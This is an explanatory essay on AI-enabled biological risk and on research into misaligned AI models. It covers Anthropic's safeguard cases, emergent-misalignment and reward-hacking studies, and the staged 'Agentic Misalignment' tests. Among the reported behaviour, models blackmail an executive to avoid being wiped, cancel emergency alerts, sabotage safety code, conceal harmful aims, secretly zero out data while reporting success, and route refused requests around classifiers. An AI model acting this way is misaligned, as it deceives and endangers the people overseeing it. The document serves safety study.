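The higher figure may overstate novices' ability, since the people who chose well may have been more able to begin with. But the models often gave bad advice, which is easier for a developer to fix than a user's lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They did not repeat the trial with people, so it remains a prediction that newer models would help novices more.

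Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that "tacit knowledge" lumps easy skills together with hard ones. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, whereas diagnosing an undocumented failure in an experiment takes years of experience. Active Site's trial gives this some support, because more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it requires tacit knowledge. Jia and colleagues also claim that the simplest route to harm needs only the basic skills. That claim is important, but outsiders can hardly check it because the details would be dangerous to publish.

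### What the 2026 models changed

Developers report their own tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

Anthropic believes its 2025 models, such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. By spring 2026, the evidence was more worrying. In tests of Mythos Preview with 33 PhD-level biologists, those using AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. However, expert graders found no plan fully workable. *CB Threat Models*, a set of outside notes on the system card, lists the model's weaknesses, including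 a tendency toward needlessly complex designs and poor judgement about which plans were feasible.

Mythos 5 followed in June. Anthropic decided that it fell short of CB-2 but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In one tabletop study, teams of generalist biologists using Mythos 5 did better than teams of specialists. According to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use it to make such weapons. Anthropic used firmer wording for Mythos 5.1 in September, judging that the model does have CB-1 capabilities and, with some uncertainty, that it lacks those of CB-2.

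These are one company's assessments of its own products, based largely on paper tests. There appears to be no public laboratory trial of 2026 models on the scale of Active Site's. The best outside evidence on laboratory judgement comes from Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026). In *LabBench*, they gave AI agents the records behind 20 real research decisions and asked what experiment to run next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints improved their choices, so the agents had much of the knowledge they needed but failed to apply it unprompted. An expert could supply such hints but a novice probably could not, which is a reason to expect experts to gain more from these models.

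Claims that AI can already design new viruses also deserve some caution. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, the pseudonymous blogger eukaryote (2026) argues that researchers in a much-publicised study of viruses that infect bacteria had trained the model on so many close relatives of its target that the result was closer to recitation than invention. The blogger still urges scientists to stop this line of work while they are ahead.

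### Materials and intent

Active Site gave its novices a fully equipped laboratory. An attacker would first have to build or borrow one and buy supplies without attracting attention, and the trial did not measure how much AI helps with that. Quite a few scientists believe current controls are enough, according to MIT Technology Review's Japanese-language article *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026).

Intent is the step with the least evidence. The same article reports Anthropic's admission that some users had asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens, but those users may have been curious or testing the safeguards. Jia and colleagues cite the roughly 131,500 degrees that US universities awarded in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 as evidence that laboratory skills are common. A sceptic could argue that if so many people have the skills and almost none of them attack anyone, the desire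 to do so must be rare, and AI does not supply it.

The usual reply is that even a very rare intent becomes dangerous if AI makes enough people capable of an attack. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one person in a million would attack if able to. A group of ten thousand capable people would probably include no such person, but a group of ten million would include about ten. This reply holds only if AI enlarges the capable group that much, so it has to be judged against the laboratory evidence.

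It also leaves out people who already have the expertise. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert with bad intentions would need only a model that is strong in biology, even if it is weak at everything else. States have biology experts and may not even have to tell them what the work is for. Anthropic notes that the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

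### Five cases from Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could also support weapons. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm, so none of the cases is clearly misuse. The cases were worrying because of the subject of the research, the institutions behind it and the effort that went into evading Anthropic's controls.

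In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work that could make a virus more dangerous. The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions, in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts in May. The operator returned within days and changed the platform to send requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator had described as a fix for excessive refusals.

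Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on a virus of pandemic concern. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to its weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic believes these models gave mainly clerical help.

The safeguards did not stop the rest. A customer of a different reseller used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on a group of dangerous viruses in about an hour. Two researchers worked on toxins largely unimpeded, and one of them told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Anthropic had built its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, but these two were experts studying new compounds that might become medicines or poisons.

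Anthropic does not take the cases as a sign of an imminent attack. Its review of 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But a classifier cannot determine intent from a technical question, and Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes such an arrangement. Everyone can use Fable, which has biology safeguards, while organisations apply for access to Mythos, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions.

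Blocking too much hinders defenders. When the biosecurity researcher Stephen Turner tried to use AI agents to fact-check a review of the field, nearly every model refused, and he finished the job by hand (Turner, 2026, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*). To reduce false alarms, Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards in August to block about 85 per cent fewer biology requests, though they still barred work with obvious dual uses (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

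### What safeguards could be worth

The most detailed estimates of how AI and safeguards change the risk come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. In it, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, both unconditionally and under various assumptions about AI. The table gives the median expert's answers. The last column multiplies each by 100,000 to give the minimum expected deaths implied by the forecast.

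| Scenario | Chance in 2028 | Expected deaths, at least |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a dangerous virus | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% | 400 |

The experts thus expected safeguards to remove about nine tenths of the added risk in the third scenario. Under these safeguards, developers would have to keep the weights of the strongest models private and protect those models against jailbreaks, and the law would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

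Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey answers imply that the median expert should have put the risk at 1.5 per cent, five times the starting estimate, within months of the survey.

But o3 was also among the models in Active Site's trial, where AI users completed the core work no more often than the others. Perhaps a troubleshooting test is a poor guide to what novices can do, or the experts were thinking of more skilled attackers. The trial is also relevant to forecasts that assume a large rise in the number of capable people. GovAI's forecast requires an increase of ten percentage points, and the survey's third scenario requires half of non-experts to succeed. Nothing like either occurred in mid-2025, at least among novices with eight weeks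 to learn. The most useful thing a new trial could establish is whether 2026 models would produce such a rise.

The probabilities are the experts' opinions about an event with hardly any precedents, and the experts had just misjudged the pace of AI by several years. Their estimates are better evidence of which measures they think would help than of the exact size of the risk.

### Models that nobody can recall

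The lowest of the AI forecasts assumes that the strongest models stay closed. An open-weight model would lack the protections that limited one of Anthropic's researchers to the company's weakest models, and a user can cheaply train away its refusals.

Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. Anthropic gave Fable 5 stronger biology safeguards than earlier models, relaxed them two months later and could still tighten them again. By contrast, a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in an open-weight model can take down its own copy but cannot delete everyone else's, so it has to judge the danger correctly before release. Anthropic's system cards show how hard that judgement has become.

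Open-weight models have tended to be less capable than the best closed ones, so defenders have some time to prepare before attackers can download similar capabilities. Open release also has benefits, including for researchers whose legitimate questions closed models refuse to answer. Checks on DNA orders do not interfere with those questions, and they work whichever model a customer has consulted, even one with no safeguards left.

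## The fear of a malevolent machine and models that turned hostile

The popular fear of AI is that the machine itself will want to cause harm, whereas in misuse a person does. The idea is older than computers. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", manufactured workers rise up and kill almost everyone.

Researchers who worry about AI have long argued that the fear of a malevolent machine misplaces the danger, because a capable machine with a badly chosen goal could do enormous damage without any ill will. The incidents of 2026 mostly support this view. But since 2025, several teams have produced models that express open hostility to people, although nobody trained them to. The researchers' argument gave little reason to expect such models.

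### What Americans say they fear

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest of any poll to asking people to rank the hazards. Asked which concerned them more, 52 per cent of Americans chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The public puts misuse first, though a third is a large minority for a danger that has so far produced no known victims. The option about autonomous agents doesn't mention malice, so it also covers agents that harm people while trying to do something else.

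Other polls asked less specific questions. A Politico poll, described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), asked about an outcome but not its cause. So did one item in a survey by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, covered in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation, asked about human control, as Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. A year earlier, the survey behind Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* asked about domination.

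| Source | When | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Future AI systems potentially threatening human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat concerned 35% |
| Labow | September 2026 | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |
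| ABC News | October 2026 | Human extinction due to the growth of AI | High risk 33% |
| Verasight | July–August 2025 | "AI dominating humans" | Extremely concerned 21%, very 20%, somewhat 28% |

The question about control is the easiest to misread. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, present the result alongside the risk that powerful models could evade human control and hurt humanity. But someone could call human control very important because they fear something like Skynet, because they worry about agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, or because they think a person should be accountable for mortgage decisions.

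A question about AI breaking into computers is similarly ambiguous. ABC News reports that 73 per cent of Americans see a high risk of "AI hacking secure computer systems", which sounds like a machine acting alone. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) describes the same result as a risk of AI "leading to hacking", which would include a criminal using a chatbot. A poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* is closer to the popular fear, finding that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But that worry could be about a machine that hates people or one that is indifferent to them.

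Poll results on AI risk depend as much on the answer scale as on the subject. A Politico poll found that nearly two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and another poll within about a month of it found that 33 per cent saw a high risk of extinction. The results are close once people who chose "moderate" are left out of the Politico figure, which then falls to 37 per cent. Similarly, Verasight's headline figure of 69 per cent falls to 41 per cent without those who were only "somewhat" concerned. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys of general attitudes to AI and found the same sensitivity to wording. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37 per cent chose it.

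The fear has also become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. Both groups saw the same AI progress over those years, so the difference probably partly reflects politics and which news people follow. Polls are poor evidence of how machines will behave, though they are good evidence of what voters will support.

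### Competence without malice

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gives the standard reply to the fear that AI might turn evil. It lists this fear as a myth about advanced AI and says the real worry is that AI might become very competent while having goals that conflict with ours. Its example is a person in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill that is in the way.

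The computer scientist Steve Omohundro worked out an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argues that, without special precautions, a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. These behaviors would help it win more games, because it can't play while switched off and more computing power would make it play better. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will appear unless designers counteract them.

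In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the argument into two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine need not be wise or kind, and could care only about paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some goals are useful for achieving a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists survival, resources, better technology, greater intelligence and keeping one's present goals. The last is the least obvious, but a machine that wants paperclips has a reason to keep that goal, because fewer paperclips will be made if someone changes it to want stamps.

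Neither thesis explains why a careful engineer would give a machine the wrong goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave an explanation, which Krakovna (2015) summarises in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*. If people care about n features of the world but their written objective mentions only k of them, a system that optimises the objective will give up any amount of the other n − k features for the smallest gain in those k. It will therefore often push the unmentioned features to extremes. Krakovna's example is a self-driving car told to reach the airport as fast as possible but not given any instruction to value speed limits or pedestrians. Russell's line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," from *Human Compatible* (2019), summarises the related argument that a machine has to survive to achieve its goal.

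The argument requires that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, that resources and survival are useful for most goals, that people will leave something important out of the goal they give the machine, and that the machine is capable enough to prevail when its goal conflicts with ours. It doesn't require the machine to hate us. Even Skynet's attack in the second Terminator film is mostly self-preservation, since it comes after its operators panic and try to switch it off.

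The argument has proved to be a good prediction. The agents that attacked Hugging Face collected credentials without any sign of ill will. In 2015, Krakovna warned that AI systems with internet access could hack other computers, and that researchers would be tempted to skip containment because it is inconvenient.

### Goals learned from human text

The classic argument that powerful AI will probably be destructive often infers "a terrible goal is likely" from "any goal is possible", which does not follow. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) identifies the missing assumption, which is that an AI's goal is a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. But language models don't get their goals at random. Developers first train them to imitate an enormous quantity of human writing, from which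 they pick up roughly human aims as well as grammar.

Bostrom thought a digital mind built directly from a human template, by which he meant a simulated brain, might inherit human motives. A model trained on text is a much looser copy, but human writing still shapes it, unlike the hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow made a different objection to the argument in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He granted the assumption that an agent's desires are drawn at random and used decision theory to work out which choices such agents would favour. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, keep more options open or preserve the agent's present desires. He did not find a general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and he concluded that the theory gives only weak support to a prediction of catastrophe. This undermines the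 claim that disaster is the default outcome, but it is much less reassuring about a particular agent that already has a goal, a deadline and a stolen password.

AI Frontiers also concedes that its objection has weakened with time. Reasoning models first learn by imitating people, but a second stage of training rewards them for reaching correct answers by any reasoning that works, much as AlphaZero learned board games by playing rather than by copying people. That stage could pull a model's goals away from the human ones it started with. This warning has held up better than the article's reassurance that one could hardly imagine Claude 4 or GPT-5 neurotically counting and recounting paperclips. The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved much like that when they worked for days to satisfy a check that did not exist.

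The second weakness in the objection, which matters more for the fear of malice, is that a human-like model can still be harmful. AI Frontiers points out that humans commit crimes and wage war without having exotic goals. Human writing is also full of liars, sadists and tyrants, and it includes a century of stories about machines that turn on their makers, so a model that has learned to imitate people has learned to imitate these too.

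### Insecure code and hostile answers

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found the evidence by accident. They took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main public models, and trained it further on 6,000 short coding exchanges. In each one, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without disclosing the flaw. The examples did not mention AI, power or hurting anyone.

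The researchers then asked the model about other things. When they asked for its philosophical thoughts about humans and AI, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humanity. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it named prominent Nazis. It gave a user who said he was bored dangerous advice about sleeping pills. About 20 per cent of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

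The 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions that the researchers chose partly because they drew out striking answers, and a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world invites a hostile reply. On a wider set of 48 questions, fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. Another AI model scored each answer for alignment and discarded incoherent ones. The trained model therefore usually behaved normally, but a product that gave the public misaligned answers at even the lower rate would soon be withdrawn from sale.

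The control conditions are the most informative part of the study. Training on secure code produced no hostility, so coding practice alone was not the cause. In another version, the assistant wrote the same insecure programs, but the user asked for them for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The hostility practically disappeared, because the request changed what writing insecure code implied about the assistant.

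The training had not simply removed the model's refusals. Betley and colleagues compared it with a copy of GPT-4o that they had trained to comply with harmful requests. On a standard test of refusals, this jailbroken copy accepted roughly 65 per cent of the requests, while the insecure-code model accepted only about 4 per cent. Yet the insecure-code model was far more likely to give hostile answers to the open questions, in which users had not asked for anything harmful.

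The team also trained some models to write insecure code only when a particular tag appeared in the user's message. These models gave misaligned answers to about half of the selected questions when the tag was present, but the rate was below 0.1 per cent without it. A tester who did not know the tag would almost certainly have passed them as safe.

### Later replications

The effect varies widely between models. Betley and colleagues found it at a rate of roughly 5 per cent in an open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and hardly at all in GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. In the version of the study that *Nature* published in January 2026, the rate was about 50 per cent in the newer GPT-4.1. More capable models seemed to generalize more broadly from the same bad examples.

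Training on harmful data other than insecure code can also make a model broadly misaligned. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and 99 per cent were coherent, whereas the earlier open-weight models had often produced nonsense. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

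Bad advice and hidden security flaws could hurt somebody, so a model might associate them with ill will. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) removed most of that connection by using examples of an assistant gaming the scoring of trivial tasks, known as reward hacking. In one such task, the assistant stuffed a poem with words that would raise its score from an automatic marker. After training on these examples, GPT-4.1 wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator and looked for ways to avoid being shut down.

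### Which character the model plays

The leading explanation for why training on bad code can lead a model to praise tyrants is that it changes the character the model plays. A model trained on human writing can continue a text in the voice of almost any character, and later training makes it settle on one, the helpful assistant. New training examples are then evidence about who this assistant is, and someone who slips flaws into a stranger's program without telling them is probably not a nice person in other respects.

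A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose a model is 999 times as likely to play an honest assistant as a malicious one, and the malicious character is 100 times as likely to hide a flaw in code. Each example of a hidden flaw multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 100:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a malicious character writes this ÷ chance that an honest one does)

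After one example, the odds against the malicious character fall from 999:1 to about 10:1. After a second, they are about 10:1 in its favour. If the user asked for flawed code to use in a class, an honest assistant would be about as likely to write it as a malicious one, so the odds would barely change. This matches the result in the control condition.

Real training adjusts billions of numbers in small steps and does not perform this calculation. Taken literally, the calculation also predicts that 6,000 examples would make a model malicious all the time, but the models were not. A model can also fit the examples by learning a narrow habit, such as "write insecure code when asked for code", and presumably it learns some of that habit and some general malice.

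*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports more direct evidence from inside the model. The OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, each tending to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad examples and looked for the features that had changed most. They named the one that stood out the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to the words of morally dubious characters. Several of the other features involved related to sarcasm and satire.

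When the researchers artificially raised the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o, its answers became misaligned, and when they suppressed the feature in a misaligned model, the answers improved. The feature is therefore part of the cause. They also produced misalignment through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of written examples. A reasoning model that they rewarded for wrong answers sometimes wrote in its chain of thought that it was playing a "bad boy persona".

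This strongly supports the character explanation, though "persona" is a label the researchers chose for a pattern of numbers after reading the texts that activate it. One feature doesn't account for everything a misaligned model does.

### A model that learned to cheat

All these experiments used data that somebody had made bad on purpose. A developer could object that it would never train a product on hidden security flaws. Anthropic's study of November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, came closer to ordinary practice. ("RL" is reinforcement learning.)

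The team took a model early in its development and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit with a "success" signal before the tests have run. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were open to such tricks. As expected, the model learned to cheat. At about the same time, its scores on every measure of misalignment got worse, although nothing in the training had rewarded deceit or sabotage.

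When the researchers asked the model about its goals, its reasoning in about half of the responses included a plan to look well behaved while privately holding a harmful aim. In one response, it reasoned that its real goal was to hack into Anthropic's servers, then gave the user a reassuring answer about being helpful. In a separate test, the team asked it to work on code for a safety research project to detect cheating, and it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts.

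The sabotage is more serious than the dinner invitations to Nazis, because the model was doing a job with software tools and its actions would have made its own cheating harder to catch. But this was an experiment in which Anthropic had taught the model the tricks and selected tasks where they worked. The study therefore shows what can follow from cheating, but not how often it does in normal development.

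Training also rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating, yet they turned out indifferent rather than malicious, so learning to cheat evidently does not always make a model hostile. Perhaps the models had learned to associate their tricks with persistence, a trait found in good people as well as bad, but no published experiment has tested that.

### A motive or an imitation

The hostile answers look worse than anything the agents did in the summer of 2026, by the rough test used for the earlier incidents. When a model gives dangerous advice to a bored user, the harm doesn't serve an assigned goal, and it is hard to name another goal that it does serve.

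A motive, however, usually involves more than a hostile sentence. A person who wants to hurt someone keeps wanting to, makes plans, and gives up other things to do it. The model trained on insecure code answered most questions pleasantly, and it might praise slavery in one reply and help with a recipe in the next. This seems more like slipping in and out of a role than having a lasting motive. The sarcasm features also suggest this, since people write satire without meaning it.

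Anthropic's cheating model is harder to explain as imitation. It concealed an aim and acted consistently with that concealment, and its behaviour shifted together across several different tests. One can still call this imitation, because scheming machines in stories also conceal their aims, but the word explains less here. If a model acts as a saboteur consistently enough, in enough situations, there may be no further fact about whether it "really" wants to sabotage anything, or at least none that would help the people whose project it sabotaged.

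Before the evidence existed, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argued in *Role Play with Large Language Models* that a chatbot has no wish to survive in the human sense, but that one playing a character with that wish could cause as much harm as a machine that really had it, if given access to email or a bank account. Staged tests in which models blackmail people to avoid being replaced also raise the question of whether a model wants to survive or is playing a character that does.

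Whether a model is playing a hostile role or has a hostile motive makes little difference to a single harmful act, but it matters more the longer the plan. A lasting takeover would need many copies of a model to keep the same aim for weeks, through unrelated tasks, while hiding it from people looking for it. A role that the model drops when the conversation changes is badly suited to this, but an aim that survives new instructions and further training might sustain it. The most useful evidence about whether a model has a hostile motive may therefore be how hard the motive is to remove.

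### How easily it was reversed

In OpenAI's experiments, the misalignment was easy to remove. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. About 120 examples brought the rate of misaligned answers back to zero, compared with the 6,000 examples in Betley and colleagues' original dataset. Good examples from an unrelated subject also worked. The model seems to have kept its ability to act as a helpful assistant, which fits the idea of a change of character better than the idea of a deep new goal.

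Anthropic got a less reassuring result when it gave its cheating model the usual safety training, in which people or other models rate its replies in ordinary conversations. The model then behaved well in conversations but remained misaligned in some of the longer tasks where it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only by chatting would have thought the problem was solved. Safety training that included situations more like those tasks worked better, and so did preventing the cheating in the first place.

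The most effective remedy for the effort it took was a change of wording. During training, the researchers told the model that cheating on these tasks was acceptable and would help them understand the tasks. The model still cheated nearly all the time, but the broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Anthropic calls the method inoculation prompting and has begun to use it when training Claude. Like the computer-security class in the first study, the method works because cheating with permission does not imply bad character.

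All these fixes depend on someone noticing the problem. OpenAI's work offers some help, because the toxic persona feature could become active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, before behavioural tests had detected anything. But a developer has to examine the inside of its model to see this. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it on careless data is unlikely to check, and someone who wants a hostile model can make one cheaply and has no reason to reverse it.

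## Blackmail and sabotage in staged tests

The hostile models described so far had learned from bad examples or from cheating. Ordinary commercial models have also blackmailed people and left a man to die, though only in fictional scenes that researchers wrote to provoke such behavior. Researchers disagree about whether these tests reveal any motive, though people often cite them as proof that AI will turn on its users.

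### The blackmail experiment

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), a model plays Alex, an agent that reads and sends email for a fictional company. The emails reveal that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair and that he plans to wipe Alex that afternoon and install another system. Nobody tells the model to act on either fact. In one run, Claude Opus 4 threatened to send details of the affair to Johnson's wife and superiors: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

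Anthropic ran the scene 100 times on each of 16 models. It varied both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the company's plans and the model's assigned goal, which was usually to serve American interests. To test a conflict without a threat, Anthropic used a second scene, in which a supposed rival company that shared the model's goal asked the model for confidential defence blueprints.

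| Model | Blackmail: threat and conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leaked blueprints: conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
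| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

With neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one run, by Llama 4 Maverick, leaked anything.

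Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. In 500 runs, the model called the situation a test in 64.8 per cent and real in 21.4 per cent, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs it called real and 6.5 per cent of those it called tests. Asking the question seems to have reduced blackmail overall. Even if the model had blackmailed every time it gave no verdict, the total would have been about 30 per cent, far below its usual rate.

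Forbidding the behaviour reduced it but did not stop it. When Anthropic told Opus 4 not to exploit personal affairs or disclose confidential information, blackmail fell from 96 to 37 per cent and leaks from 96 to 75 per cent. In a far less realistic test, the executive was stuck in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert to the emergency services. Seven of the ten models in the published results cancelled it in more than half of their runs.

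### What newer models do

These rates are out of date. *From 8B to Frontier*, an outside study of 22 models, found that OpenAI and Anthropic had substantially reduced the problem in GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to Claw Times, Anthropic trained Claude partly on descriptions of its intended character and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably, none of which were related to the blackmail scenario.

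A perfect score on a well-known test can still be misleading. Claw Times reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenes much like the tests, almost stopped blackmailing but misbehaved in unfamiliar scenes much more often than later models. Sonnet 4.5 may also have recognised the original test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent when Anthropic's researchers suppressed its internal signs of knowing that it was in a test.

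Lynch and colleagues tested newer models for new failures, running each model 20 times in each scene. In one scene, a research agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment because it would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent, and the project leader has overruled the agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times secretly. In one run it replaced the data that the experiment depended on with zeros, reported success and admitted this only when the leader asked pointed questions. The other eleven models all interfered at times, but they nearly always told the team, and the only one that hid anything was Kimi K2.6, in a single run.

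In another scene, which tests for misuse, a company founder wants help hiding a payment to himself from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Together, all the models altered records in 119 of 260 runs and committed secret sabotage in 12 of 240. The gap suggests that these models were more likely to help a dishonest user than to deceive an honest one. However, the researchers wrote both scenes and tuned them against particular models, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere.

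In 2025, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use. Lynch and colleagues describe one real event that comes close. An agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives agents broad permissions, submitted code to the programming library matplotlib, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

### What the blackmail is evidence of

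Anthropic argues that the blackmail was deliberate because the models wrote in their reasoning that it was unethical but would serve their goals. The blackmail disappeared when Anthropic removed the threat and the conflict, so one or both caused it. It also appeared in models from every developer tested, so one company's training methods can't explain it. Anthropic concludes that an agent with similar access and a similar reason to resist might act the same way in a real company. It expects such cases to be rare, and it does not conclude that models have a preference for blackmail.

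*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at AISI, disputes much of this kind of reasoning. It compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. When a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, her trainers took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see.

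Summerfield and colleagues suspect that the blackmail scene prompts its result in a similar way. Anthropic had written emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the rest of the board was out of reach and that his likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic also concedes that putting the affair and the shutdown so close together may have invited the model to connect them. Opus 4 chose blackmail over defeat 96 per cent of the time after Anthropic had closed off nearly every other option, so the figure is very weak evidence of how often an email agent in real use would blackmail anyone.

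Anthropic deliberately closed off the alternatives to find out whether safety training would hold when a model had no easy way to succeed. An artificial scene is reasonable for that purpose, and the control condition still shows that the threat or the conflict made a difference. But it doesn't show how large that difference would be outside one carefully tuned scene.

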